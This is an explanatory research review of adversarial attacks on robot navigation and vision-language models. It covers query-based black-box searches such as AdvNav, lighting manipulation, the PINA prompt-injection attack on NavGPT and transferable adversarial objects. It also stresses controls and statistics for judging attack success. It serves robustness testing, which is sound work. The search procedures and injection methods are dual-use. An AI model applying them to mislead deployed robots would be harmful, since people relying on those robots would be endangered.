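Each R2R attack took an average of 40 minutes on one NVIDIA A40, a data-centre graphics processor, and each RxR attack took 90 minutes. That comes to about 182 hours of processor time for the 273 R2R attacks and 381 hours for the 254 RxR attacks. Someone who wanted to disrupt a single corridor would need only one attack, so the computing time burdens researchers more than an attacker. This burden explains the sampling of RxR, the use of half the R2R attacks for the ablations and the standard setting of 300 batches.

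Yang and colleagues did not build any of their objects. They say their work does not address whether the attack could be deployed in the real world, but that it may be possible. Earlier researchers had shown that some adversarial images still work after printing, and others had moved VLN agents from simulators to real robots. Chen and colleagues have since 3D-printed objects with optimised textures and tested them on a real robot arm. The arm failed about 67% of the time over 100 trials of each task, in which they varied the object's position. To prepare the textures for such changes, they randomly varied distance, viewpoint, brightness and blur during optimisation. A navigating robot is harder to attack, because its camera moves through the building and may see the object from across a room.

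Yang and colleagues also thought a black-box version of their attack was plausible but would take more computation. Li and Jiang's query attack on HAMT needed little, averaging 6.77 rounds of about 32 seconds each, or less than four minutes per instruction on a smaller graphics card. But its noise pattern has only a few parameters to tune. A query attack on a sofa's texture would have to search far more values, redraw the sofa for each attempt, and find one texture that worked for many instructions.

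## Why others allow the attacker only inputs and outputs

The makers of many deployed robots keep their models' weights secret, so outside testers can't compute gradients. A query black-box test instead uses the target model's outputs to choose the next inputs. Li and Jiang argue that such tests are more realistic than white-box ones, need fewer resources and are easier to apply to different kinds of model. Their attack, AdvNav, is a good check on that argument because they ran it on two very different navigators.

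### The case for testing without the weights

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024) built MapGPT, one of those two navigators, from written prompts around OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4V. To run their published code, a user needs an API key, which lets a program send requests to OpenAI's servers. Because OpenAI keeps GPT-4V's weights secret, nobody outside the company can compute a gradient through the model, so even the people who designed MapGPT can't run a white-box attack on it. A hospital that wanted to test a delivery robot before buying it might well be in the same position.

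An attacker can often query a model without having access to its weights. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Xiao et al., 2022) gives two examples. A company may ship customers a copy of the model that they can run, or it may offer the model as an online service. Either way, a customer can try as many inputs as time and money allow.

Query attacks use less memory than gradient attacks, but they can require many runs of the model. Computing gradients through a whole episode requires storing the intermediate results of every step and working backwards through them, so memory use grows with the length of the route. A query attack only runs the model forwards, and AdvNav needed about 2.4 GB of graphics card memory to attack HAMT. But AdvNav may run the same episode up to 200 times to find one attack, and MapGPT's standard settings allow 15 moves per episode, so one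 attack on MapGPT could take 3,000 requests to a paid service. Presumably for this reason, Li and Jiang tested 2,349 instructions on HAMT and only 165 on MapGPT.

Query attacks carry over easily from one design to another. AdvNav uses the same search for HAMT and MapGPT, whereas a white-box attacker would need a separate way of computing gradients for each, if one existed. But a weak result may only mean that the search was poor, as the robot-arm tests showed.

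### Searching without gradients

One way to search is to estimate the gradient from pairs of trials. Let $x$ be the list of numbers the attacker can change and $L(x)$ the damage in a trial with those numbers. The finite-difference estimate of the slope for number $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x+h e_i)-L(x-h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $h$ is a small step and $e_i$ is a list with 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. In words, the attacker raises one number slightly, lowers it slightly, and compares the damage.

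Suppose the attacker controls only the brightness and contrast of the robot's images, currently set to 0.2 and 0.5. The attacker measures damage by how many metres from the goal the robot stops. The step $h$ is 0.1.

| Number | Damage when raised by 0.1 | Damage when lowered by 0.1 | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 4.6 | 4.2 | (4.6 − 4.2) ÷ 0.2 = 2 |
| Contrast | 3.9 | 4.9 | (3.9 − 4.9) ÷ 0.2 = −5 |

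Brighter images and lower contrast both do more damage, and contrast matters more. If the attacker moves each setting by 0.02 times its slope, brightness goes to 0.24 and contrast to 0.40. The attacker then runs four more trials from these new settings.

Estimating the slope for each input value takes two queries. Pan and colleagues attacked game-playing and driving models that took 84-by-84-pixel images as input, so one full estimate required 14,112 queries. They cut this to between about 1,200 and 6,100 by testing a random sample of pixels and then the neighbours of those with steep slopes. They also printed a patch and placed it in front of a small camera-guided robot. The patch optimised with queries succeeded at 50% of viewing angles, compared with 55% for one optimised with gradients.

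The lighting attack by Li and colleagues uses a rougher version of the same idea. The attacker controls one number, the brightness of the room. In each round, the attacker runs the whole episode once with the light slightly brighter and once with it slightly darker, then moves the brightness by 0.05 towards whichever setting led the robot further astray. Occasionally the attacker steps the other way to keep the search from getting stuck.

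The attacker can also use an evolutionary search, which means trying several patterns, keeping the most damaging ones, and making new patterns by mixing their numbers and adding random changes. This requires only a ranking of the patterns, so it can still work when the damage changes in jumps and has no useful slope.

An attacker can also learn by trial and error. In *White-Box and Black-Box Adversarial Attacks to Obstacle Avoidance in Mobile Robots*, Raño and Christensen (2023) studied a robot that drives to a goal while avoiding obstacles, and a second robot that attacks it by disturbing its sensor readings. In their white-box method, they modelled the interaction between the robots mathematically and computed the attacker's control signals in advance. In their black-box method, the attacker lacked full knowledge of that interaction and used reinforcement learning to work out how to respond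 as it unfolded. Both methods found successful attacks.

"White-box" has a slightly different meaning in that study, since the attacker knows the dynamics of the two robots. The black-box attacker can react to what the victim does, while the white-box attacker follows a fixed plan, so any difference in their success might come from this rather than from what they know.

### Why navigation gives a search little guidance

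Researchers developed most query attacks for models that make one decision per input. An image classifier may report its confidence immediately, so the attacker can tell whether the last change helped. In navigation, the attacker may have to wait until the end of the episode to find out whether a change had any effect.

The result is then often just yes or no. If ten noise patterns all leave the robot stopping by the fridge, they have the same success rate and the search can't rank them. SPL and navigation error are more detailed, but in R2R the robot moves between fixed points, so a slight influence on it usually changes neither measure. Li and Jiang note that on short routes both measures also behave almost like a yes-or-no result.

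The robot may also correct the errors an attack causes. Chen, Lin and colleagues tested MapGPT on REVERIE, a set of tasks that briefly describe a target object instead of giving step-by-step directions. MapGPT returned to a place it had already visited in 49% of cases, and in 80% of those it corrected a wrong path at least once. A noise pattern could therefore cause a wrong turn early on and still appear harmless at the end.

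Li and colleagues give extra weight to late deviations to deal with this, but their whole-route score helped only slightly. On FLaRe, one of the two models they attacked, it raised ASR by 0.6 to 2.1 points compared with scoring only the final distance.

### How AdvNav searches

AdvNav combines two scores. The trajectory score measures what happened to the whole route:

$$G = \lambda\,\text{Norm}(\Delta\text{NE}) - (1-\lambda)\,\text{Norm}(\Delta\text{SPL}).$$

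Here NE is the navigation error, $\Delta$ is the change from a run with unaltered images, and Norm puts the two measures on similar scales. Li and Jiang set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so the two count equally. $G$ rises when the robot stops farther from the goal or takes a less efficient route.

The action score measures how close the robot came to making wrong moves:

$$R = \sum_t \big(z_t^{\text{wrong}} - z_t^{\text{right}}\big),$$

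where $z_t^{\text{right}}$ is the probability of the correct move at step $t$ and $z_t^{\text{wrong}}$ is the probability of the most likely incorrect one. Suppose that some noise lowers the probability of the correct turn from 0.90 to 0.55 and raises that of the likeliest wrong turn from 0.05 to 0.35. The robot still turns correctly, so if nothing else changes, $G$ stays at zero. But that step's contribution to $R$ rises from −0.85 to −0.20, which tells the attacker that the noise is worth developing.

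The search goes as follows:

1. The attacker takes the noise found so far and adds ten different patterns to it, one at a time. The robot attempts the whole instruction with each of the ten results.
2. If a candidate made the robot leave the correct route, the attacker compares its $G$ with that of the earlier noise. Otherwise the attacker compares $R$.
3. The attacker discards candidates that bring no improvement. Among the rest, any candidate that diverted the robot ranks above all those that only made a wrong move more likely.
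4. The best candidate becomes the new noise. If no candidate brought an improvement, the attacker keeps the old noise and subtracts patterns in the next round instead of adding them, or the reverse.
5. The two highest-ranked candidates become the parents of the next ten.

With up to 20 rounds of ten candidates, one instruction takes at most 200 runs.

### What AdvNav did to HAMT and MapGPT

Li and Jiang tested HAMT in 11 buildings. For MapGPT, they sampled 15 instructions per building and used either Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, or GPT-4V, which dates from 2023. For comparison, they designed three simpler attacks and tuned them with the same query budget. One changes the brightness of the whole image, one covers part of it with a black patch, and one adds Gaussian noise, a fine random grain. The table gives the ASR, counted only over instructions the robot completes with clean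 images.

| Attack | HAMT | MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | MapGPT with GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 7.67% | 48.60% | 55.26% |
| Black patch | 38.74% | 17.78% | 27.40% |
| Gaussian noise | 19.10% | 58.76% | 76.92% |
| AdvNav | 49.70% | 65.96% | 87.30% |

The HAMT percentages fit 739 failures among 1,487 instructions that HAMT completed normally. Its SPL fell from 57.69% to 29.35%, and it stopped an average of 6.05 metres from the goal, up from 3.94. ASR ranged from 33.85% in one building to 100% in another, though the building with 100% seems to have had only six instructions that HAMT could complete in the first place. (None of these figures is directly comparable with the white-box results on HAMT.)

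Among the simpler attacks, those that remove part of the view harm HAMT most, while those that change the whole image harm MapGPT most. Li and Jiang suggest that the two models have different visual weaknesses. AdvNav is the strongest attack on both, but on MapGPT it beats Gaussian noise by only 7 points with Qwen3-VL and 10 points with GPT-4V. Each of those tests had fewer than 100 clean successes, so gaps of this size could be due to chance.

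The lead on HAMT is more solid, and Li and Jiang looked into where it comes from by removing parts of the method. They used a sample of 165 instructions:

| Version of the search | ASR on HAMT |
|---|---|
| Random search with neither score | 23.40% |
| Trajectory score only | 30.85% |
| Action score only | 45.74% |
| Both scores, without building up the noise over rounds | 26.60% |
| Both scores, with one fixed pattern | 38.30% |
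| Full method | 47.87% |

Random search alone made HAMT fail nearly a quarter of the instructions it would otherwise have completed. HAMT is therefore fairly sensitive to haze in general, and about half of AdvNav's result doesn't depend on the scores. In a separate test with ten candidates per round, a longer search raised ASR from 38.20% after 10 rounds to 47.19% after 20, but 25 rounds brought no further gain.

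### How much the attacker sees

The same experiment indicates roughly how much AdvNav relies on the attacker's knowledge of the goal, the correct route and the probability of each move. The percentages are consistent with HAMT completing 94 instructions normally and failing 22 of them under random search, 29 with the trajectory score alone and 45 with the full method.

An attacker who knew the goal but could see only where the robot went would have caused seven more failures than one trying random noise. The other 16 extra failures depended on the action score. Although the attack is labelled "black-box", most of the benefit of its guidance comes from information that a person watching the robot wouldn't have.

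As designed, MapGPT returns a written thought, a plan and the letter of one option, such as "B", but an attacker would also need the probabilities of the other letters to compute the action score. Only some online services report these probabilities.

An attacker with enough access to alter the robot's camera images could just as well black out the picture. Each search produces noise for only one instruction, so the attacker would also have to make the robot repeat the same errand from the same starting point, perhaps dozens of times, before the noise was ready. A manufacturer with a simulator can do all this easily. Li and Jiang present AdvNav partly as a tool for stress tests, and it makes more sense in that role than as a model of a real intruder.

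The lighting attack comes closer to what an outsider could do, because it changes the room and doesn't use action probabilities, though the attacker still has to know the goal and rerun the episode. Li and colleagues tested it on two models, SPOC and FLaRe, with three tasks each: finding an object, fetching one and visiting every room. These are the results for finding an object:

| Lighting | ASR on SPOC | ASR on FLaRe |
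|---|---|---|
| One brightness chosen at random | 23.23% | 12.20% |
| Constant brightness found by search | 60.38% | 47.27% |
| The same, with the light also switched on and off | 96.23% | 52.73% |

Some of these robots may have failed simply because they couldn't see with the light off. On SPOC, timing the switches added only about 10 percentage points to the attack success rate, which was 96.23% with timing and 85.85% when Li and colleagues switched the light equally often but at arbitrary moments.

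### When ordinary failures count as successful attacks

Repeated trials can overstate an attack's success if the robot doesn't always behave the same way. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so MapGPT might complete an instruction on one run and fail it on the next with identical images. A search that tries many noise patterns gives the robot many chances to fail at random, and if the search stops at the first failure, that failure is counted as a successful attack.

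If the robot has a probability $p$ of failing an instruction in an ordinary run, and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one failure in $K$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a study of attacks on chatbots. They calculate that a 1% chance of success per attempt gives about a 60% chance of at least one success in 90 attempts. At the same rate, the chance over AdvNav's maximum of 200 runs would be about 87%, even if the noise had no effect.

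Agents built on language models can be much less steady than that. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, but only 15.5% in all of five attempts. So if this agent solved a task once, it had about a 55% chance of failing at least one of the next four attempts. An "attack" that did nothing would therefore have an ASR of about 55% after four tries. Results also varied when they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero.

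HAMT is probably not affected, because it always takes its most probable move and the percentages for all four attacks on it fit the same 1,487 clean successes. The MapGPT percentages don't fit a single number. With GPT-4V, they imply 63 clean successes out of 165 instructions in the AdvNav test, 73 in the black-patch test and 76 in the brightness test. Either Li and Jiang drew different instructions for each attack, or MapGPT completed different ones when they reran it on clean images. If MapGPT completed different ones, its ordinary runs vary enough to matter.

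A comparison with the black-patch attack also suggests that chance can't account for most of AdvNav's success on MapGPT. Both attacks had the same query budget, so ordinary failures should have inflated their results equally. Yet the black-patch attack's ASR was 17.78% with Qwen3-VL and 27.40% with GPT-4V, while AdvNav's was 48 and 60 points higher, respectively. This comparison assumes that both searches used about the same number of runs and stopped by the same rule, which may not be true.

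The lighting study is more exposed to chance failures. Li and colleagues describe a robot that samples its actions from the model's probabilities, and their search ends as soon as any run fails. Their ASR figures for SPOC's object search imply between 99 and 106 clean successes, depending on the experiment, on what should be the same 200 test episodes. If the robot had behaved identically each time, that number would have stayed the same.

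The totals may also hide larger changes. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out that two runs of a web agent can have nearly equal success rates but different outcomes on many tasks. Some of the failures credited to the lighting attack would therefore probably have happened anyway, though the published figures don't show how many.

The most direct control is to give the unaltered robot as many chances as the attacked one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, did this with Llama 2, a chatbot from Meta. In earlier research, Llama 2 had given forbidden answers to 31% of a set of forbidden questions when asked each one once. When Chouldechova and colleagues asked each question 50 times, using a setting that makes answers more random but no tricks, it gave forbidden answers to 83%. The best of 17 elaborate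 attacks in the earlier research had reached 88%.

For a navigator, the tester would run each instruction with clean images as many times as the search had run it, and count the instructions that failed at least once. If 50% did and AdvNav's ASR was 66%, the noise added to the images would account for about 16 percentage points.

A second control is to stop searching, keep the noise fixed and rerun the episode, for example ten times with the noise and ten times without it. If the robot failed nine times with the noise and once without, the attack would clearly work. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a stricter rule, again for chatbots, that counts an attack only if it succeeds on every repeat. That rule excludes most failures that happen by chance, but it would also reject an attack that works nine times out of ten.

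Li and Jiang report neither control for MapGPT. Their random search comes closest, since it repeats the episode without guidance, but it still alters the images. They also ran it only on HAMT, where the problem probably doesn't arise.

### Attacking a navigator through text

*PINA* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) attacks two navigators with prompt injection, which means inserting text that a model mistakes for a command. One is NavGPT, which converts the robot's views into written descriptions and uses a GPT model to choose the next move. The other is an outdoor navigator for drones.

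PINA searches by keeping and varying candidate pieces of text. A program runs the navigator with the current text and combines several navigation measures into one damage score. PINA also uses a separate open-weight model, Llama 2, to find how the text shifts word probabilities and which words matter most. It turns these results into written suggestions, such as replacing a word that had little effect, and uses them to revise the text. It repeats these steps until the damage score passes a threshold or it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

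| Target | Best of four simpler injections, ASR | PINA, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| NavGPT with GPT-3.5 | 50.00% | 75.00% |
| NavGPT with GPT-4 | 50.00% | 75.00% |
| Drone navigator | 84.62% | 100% |

Liu, He and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker can't see or change the target's internal parameters. But they also assume that the attacker can build a simulator with the same general architecture, input and output formats and behaviour as the target. In practice they optimised the text on NavGPT with GPT-3.5. The table's row for that system is therefore a query attack, while the other two rows are transfer attacks, because the attacker never queried those targets.

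PINA's ASR uses a threshold of five standard deviations of SPL to decide whether a mission failed. This allows for some ordinary variation, unlike a rule that accepts any failure. But NavGPT navigated poorly even without an attack. With GPT-3.5, its SPL was only 14.30%, and PINA reduced it to 3.56%. The navigation error rose by just 27 centimetres, from 8.49 to 8.76 metres, so the robot had mostly been getting lost already. The damage is clearer with GPT-4, where the error rose from 7.07 to 9.51 metres.

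The NavGPT test may also have been very small. Every ASR in the main comparison is, allowing for rounding, a multiple of one sixteenth, which would fit 16 test cases. PINA's lead over the best simpler injection would then be four cases. Liu, He and colleagues also tried a defence that adds a reminder of the original goal to each instruction. It lowered PINA's ASR from 75% to 68.8%, which would be one case.

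## Testing an object on models it was not built for

An attacker who leaves a repainted sofa in a hospital corridor may be unable to query a delivery robot's model at all. They have to prepare the sofa beforehand and may never see a robot pass it, let alone make one repeat an errand 200 times. But they can design the sofa using a public model and hope that the robot's model has the same weaknesses. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of attacker against models that answer questions about images. The attacker doesn't know the target's architecture or weights, never queries it, and develops the attack entirely on a public model such as CLIP.

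A transfer test puts the tester in the same position. It may also suit a robot's owner who cannot run a white-box test or thousands of queries but could drive the robot past a set of ready-made objects. However, a weak result is hard to interpret, because the robot may be able to cope with such objects or the surrogate may have been too unlike the robot's model.

### Why an attack can carry over

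The idea of testing an object on models it was not built for is about as old as research on adversarial examples. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) credit Szegedy and colleagues (2014) and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) with establishing that adversarial examples carry over between image classifiers.

The simplest reason an object built to attack one model also works on another is that the two models share a component. Many vision-language models and some navigation systems, including LM-Nav, contain a public visual encoder such as CLIP. An object that distorts the output of one copy of CLIP will distort the output of every identical copy, whichever model contains it.

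Separately trained models can also share weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues argue that networks trained on similar data for similar purposes learn to give similar outputs for the same inputs. If two networks gave the same output for every possible picture, any picture that fooled one would fool the other, even if they computed the answer differently. In one experiment, they trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Altered pictures built using some of the classifiers fooled the others about as often, or slightly less often. A robot's model will usually differ from the surrogate by much more than a random seed.

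Models may also learn similar features, the numbers that a visual encoder passes to the rest of the model. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, compared the features of two models that control robot arms. A single linear map from one model's features explained about 65% of the variation in the other's. If such a map exists, then

$$\|\Delta g\| \;\ge\; \sigma\,\|\Delta z\| - \varepsilon,$$

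where $\Delta z$ is the shift that the patch causes in the surrogate's features and $\Delta g$ is the shift in the target's. The number $\sigma$ is the most that the map can shrink a shift, so 0.5 means that at least half of it survives. The number $\varepsilon$ allows for whatever the map doesn't explain. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 2, a shift of 10 in the surrogate guarantees a shift of at least 3 in the target. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, the formula gives −1, which guarantees nothing. The 65% figure doesn't determine either number, and a shift in features doesn't always change what the robot does.

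Zhang and colleagues studied why transfer often fails. To transfer, an altered picture must change the output of the target's encoder, and that change must persist through the rest of the model. For pairs of models, they compared the fifth of the image that mattered most to each, dividing the area the two fifths shared by the total area they covered. The overlap between CLIP-L and LLaVA, a vision-language model built around a CLIP encoder, was 0.112. This was no better than chance, since two fifths chosen at random would overlap by about 0.111 (4% of the image divided by 36%). The overlap between CLIP-L and a different encoder, SigLIP, was 0.156. An attacker who concentrates on the parts of a picture that matter to the surrogate may therefore be altering parts that hardly affect the target.

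Yahn, Tekin and colleagues report in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* that attacks built on surrogate models do poorly against object detectors with a different architecture.

### How attackers favour transfer

An attack can fit its surrogate too closely. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) review more than a hundred transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and run many of them under the same conditions. The table gives the share of altered pictures that each model misclassified when the attacker used ResNet-50 as the surrogate. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 are convolutional networks, an older design, and ViT is a transformer.

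| Method | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten small steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubled the damage to the surrogate but reduced the damage to both of the other models. Adding momentum, which makes each step partly follow the direction of earlier ones, reversed that reduction. A near-perfect white-box score is therefore a poor predictor of transfer, and an attacker who keeps the texture that works best on the surrogate may discard one that would work better on the target.

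One remedy is to build the object on several surrogates at once, so that exploiting a quirk of one model gains little. Wang, Ge and colleagues credit Liu, Chen and colleagues (2017) with the first such attack. Using four convolutional networks as surrogates instead of ResNet-50 alone, with momentum in both cases, raised ViT's error rate from 14.5% to 32.2%. VGG-16's error rate rose from 57.9% to 100%, but VGG-16 was one of the four, so that rise isn't evidence of transfer.

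Attackers also crop, rotate or relight the picture during optimisation, which discourages patterns that depend on an exact arrangement of pixels. Lu and colleagues paste their patch at a random place and angle on each frame. For a planted object, such variation may help with both unfamiliar models and unfamiliar viewpoints.

The attacker can also change what the loss measures. HAMT and MapGPT have very different final outputs, but their encoders do more similar work. The attacker can therefore ignore the surrogate's final output and push its features as far as possible from their normal values. The surrogate then doesn't have to be a navigator, and the attacker doesn't need a route or an instruction. But this loss doesn't favour any particular action, such as STOP over a left turn, so the attacker can't choose what the robot does.

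Gupta and colleagues found that attacks applied directly to a model's internal features mostly failed on independently trained models. This doesn't rule out transfer for the attacks by Lu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, which use features to guide the search but alter only pixels. The findings on images do conflict, however. Gupta and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which images designed to make vision-language models give forbidden answers failed to transfer, and they suggest that each model encodes images in its own way. But Zhang and colleagues' altered images misled commercial models that they had not used to build the attack.

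The attackers' goals probably explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues needed only a wrong description, while the other studies needed a particular kind of answer. Results from Wang, Ge and colleagues fit this explanation. Their basic attack with several surrogates made four transformers misclassify between 32% and 68% of pictures, but the same approach succeeded less than 1% of the time when the attacker wanted one particular wrong label. A transfer test for robots should report how often the robot gets lost, which is like producing any wrong label, separately from how often it reaches the attacker's destination, which is like producing a particular one.

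### Running the test

A sound test goes as follows:

1. The tester chooses the surrogates and targets, and records which encoders, designs and training data they share.
2. The tester builds an object on each surrogate and picks the final version using surrogates only.
3. The tester freezes the object before running any target. In a simulator, this means saving the texture as an ordinary image file. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend the same for altered pictures, because some studies test unrounded colour values that no ordinary image file can hold.
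4. Every model attempts the same instructions in the same scenes, from the same start positions, and continues until it stops or runs out of steps.
5. Every model repeats those episodes under the control conditions.
6. The tester enters the results in a table with one row for each source and one column for each target.

The cells on the table's diagonal hold the white-box results, where the source and the target are the same model. The tester needs these because an object that fails on an unseen model may also have failed on the model it was built on. The remaining cells hold the transfer results, which the tester has to fill in for both directions. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) describes pictures built on one version of CLIP that succeeded about 84% of the time against another version. Against ALBEF, a different vision-language model,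 they succeeded 32% to 50% of the time, depending on the task. Good transfer from one model to another doesn't imply good transfer back, according to the paper.

The clean control is the unmodified room. If the attacker adds a new object, the tester also needs a control with an ordinary object of the same size and shape in the same place, since even an ordinary sofa may block the robot's view or be mistaken for a landmark. The random-texture control has the same shape and perturbation budget as the adversarial object, but its texture is not optimised, so it measures the effect of an unusual appearance alone.

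Without a test on unaltered pictures, a model's ordinary mistakes can look like successful attacks. Wang, Ge and colleagues count every misclassified picture as a success. One target model, which its makers had trained to resist attacks, misclassified 39.7% of the pictures from the ten-step attack and 40.6% of those from the version with momentum. Because the two attacks differ greatly in strength on other models but score almost the same on this one, it probably misclassifies nearly as many unaltered pictures.

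A single control texture may not be enough either. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested plain grey, plain white and random-noise patches. They measured detector accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more damage from the patch. Faster R-CNN scored 52.53 with noise, 46.95 with grey and 45.61 with white. Researchers who used only noise as a control would have credited the difference of about seven points between noise and white to optimisation.

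### What "unseen" can mean

Researchers call a test "unseen" when something in it is new, but not always the model:

| What is new | Example | Is the model unseen? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder size | A larger version of CLIP | Yes |
| Architecture | A transformer in place of a convolutional network | Yes |
| Training set | HAMT trained on RxR instead of R2R | Yes |
| Kind of agent | MapGPT in place of HAMT | Yes |
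| Building | The same robot in another hospital | No |
| Instruction | "Go to the kitchen" in place of "find the lift" | No |
| Viewpoint | The same sofa from the far end of the corridor | No |

Yang and colleagues tested their furniture on new instructions and routes, but only with HAMT, so their results don't show how it would affect another navigation model.

The term "cross-dataset" is ambiguous. Wang, Ge and colleagues use it for attacks on an unseen model, one trained on different data from the surrogate. Zhu and colleagues use it when they build a patch with one collection of pictures and test it on another, but the detectors stay the same, so this does not test the patch on an unseen model.

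Going from HAMT to MapGPT changes the encoder, the architecture, the training data and how the agent makes decisions all at once. If an object fails on MapGPT, the tester won't know which of these changes caused the failure. Testing on intermediate targets, such as HAMT with a different encoder, would help narrow down the cause.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A tester builds an adversarial sofa using one navigator, the source, and tests it on another, the target. Each navigator completes 100 episodes in each condition.

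| Successful episodes | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82 | 80 |
| Random texture | 74 | 70 |
| Adversarial object | 41 | 55 |

On the source model, the adversarial object reduced successes by 41 compared with the clean room. A random texture alone reduced them by 8, so optimisation accounts for the other 33. On the target model, successes fell by 25, of which the random texture accounts for 10 and optimisation for 15. About 45% of the optimisation effect (15 ÷ 33) therefore carried over. Gupta and colleagues call this kind of figure, harm to the target divided by harm to the source, a transfer ratio. Without the random-texture control, the tester would have calculated 25 ÷ 41, or 61%, and overestimated how well the attack transfers.

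A hundred episodes is not many. If the tester used different, independent episodes for the two textures, the 95% margin on the target's 15 points is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30}{100}+\frac{0.55\times0.45}{100}} \approx 0.13,$$

or about 13 points. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 28 points. The source's 33 points have a similar margin, so the 45% is even less certain. A rough calculation puts it somewhere between almost nothing and 90%.

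Matched episodes help. Suppose the target attempts the same 100 episodes with both textures. In most of them it will succeed both times or fail both times, often because the route is easy or hard. Those episodes don't contribute to the difference. Suppose 20 episodes succeed with the random texture and fail with the adversarial one, and 5 do the opposite. The difference is still 15, but the margin is now

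$$\frac{1.96}{100}\sqrt{20+5-\frac{(20-5)^2}{100}} \approx 0.09,$$

or about 9 points. To get the same margin from independent samples, the tester would need roughly 200 episodes per condition.

This margin applies to only one sofa, however many times robots pass it. Another sofa built in the same way might transfer much better or worse. To measure how well a method transfers, the tester needs many objects, preferably in many buildings, and has to treat episodes as related when they involve the same object.

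### Ways to overstate transfer

A common mistake is to choose the best object after seeing the target's results. If 20 objects all leave the target with a true success rate of 55%, and the tester runs each on 100 separate episodes, the lowest of the 20 results will average around 46% by chance. Reporting only that object would overstate the damage by about nine percentage points. A tester who uses unseen models to choose an object needs other models as the final targets.

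The same problem can arise when choosing surrogates. Zhu and colleagues built patches on pairs of detectors and compared the pairs by testing each patch on all three detectors they had. The table gives mAP, with an asterisk marking results on a detector not used to build the patch.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 58.89 | 46.95 | 56.89 | 54.24 |
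| Built on YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.09 | 33.87* | 21.00 | 29.32 |
| Built on Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.15* | 28.30 | 29.03 | 28.49 |
| Built on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08* | 28.32 |

They chose YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, the pair with the lowest average, but two of the three numbers in each average are white-box results. Compared with a grey patch, the chosen pair lowered the score of its one unseen detector, SSD, by about 25 points, while the pair of Faster R-CNN and SSD lowered the score of YOLOv5 by about 31. Some detectors may be easier to fool, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but the average mostly measures success on the surrogates. The averages that Wang, Ge and colleagues report have the same defect. Their basic attack on four surrogates averages 66.8% over 13 models and defences, but 52.2% when the surrogates are excluded.

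Transfer will also look better if the targets contain the source's encoder. According to Zhang and colleagues, most studies of attacks through the encoder assume that the target's encoder is the same as the surrogate's or very similar. The attacker then has white-box access to the first part of the target. This is a fair test of a robot built from public parts, but its results should be grouped separately from those for unrelated encoders. Results for fine-tuned versions of the same model (versions trained further for particular uses) should also be grouped separately. Gupta and colleagues compared the internal features of language models on two measures of similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. Thirteen fine-tuned versions of one model scored above 0.9 on both measures. Independently developed models scored below 0.05 on one measure but from about 0.4 to 0.99 on the other.

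Reporting only the relative decline hides the target's original score. A robot whose success rate falls from 80% to 40% and one that falls from 20% to 10% have both declined by half, but the first lost 40 points and the second only 10. Dividing the original score by a very low final score also exaggerates differences between targets. In white-box attacks by Yahn and colleagues, one detector's mAP fell from 51.4 to 1.4, a nearly 38-fold reduction. Another's fell from 62.1 to 4.1, only about a 15-fold reduction, though it lost eight more points. Reporting the clean, control and attacked scores lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

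### RedPhys: one attempt, no queries

*REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) applies several of these rules on a large scale. RedPhys is a platform for testing vision-language models on questions about physical scenes, such as what a vehicle will do next or whether a robot has grasped an object. It has 832 questions, 12 attack methods and 13 target models. The tester prepares each attack once, offline, using surrogates or other software where the method needs them, and never queries a target to improve it. Each target is then tested once on the result.

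Most of the attacks that alter pictures use three versions of CLIP as surrogates. These are the average error rates over the 13 targets for the two controls and two of the attacks:

| Condition | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Clean picture | 32.9% |
| ImageMix, an unoptimised blend with a second picture | 44.8% |
| Chain-of-Attack, which alters the whole picture | 54.6% |
| PhysPatch, which alters only selected regions | 33.0% |

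The targets got 54.6% of the questions wrong under Chain-of-Attack, but that figure alone would greatly exaggerate the attack's effect, because they got about a third wrong without it. The attack raised the error rate by 21.7 points, which was 9.8 points more than ImageMix did. The 9.8-point difference probably understates what optimisation contributed, because ImageMix changes the image much more. It visibly blends in a picture of the wrong answer at 30% strength, while Chain-of-Attack can change each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255. A random pattern with the same limit would have been a closer control.

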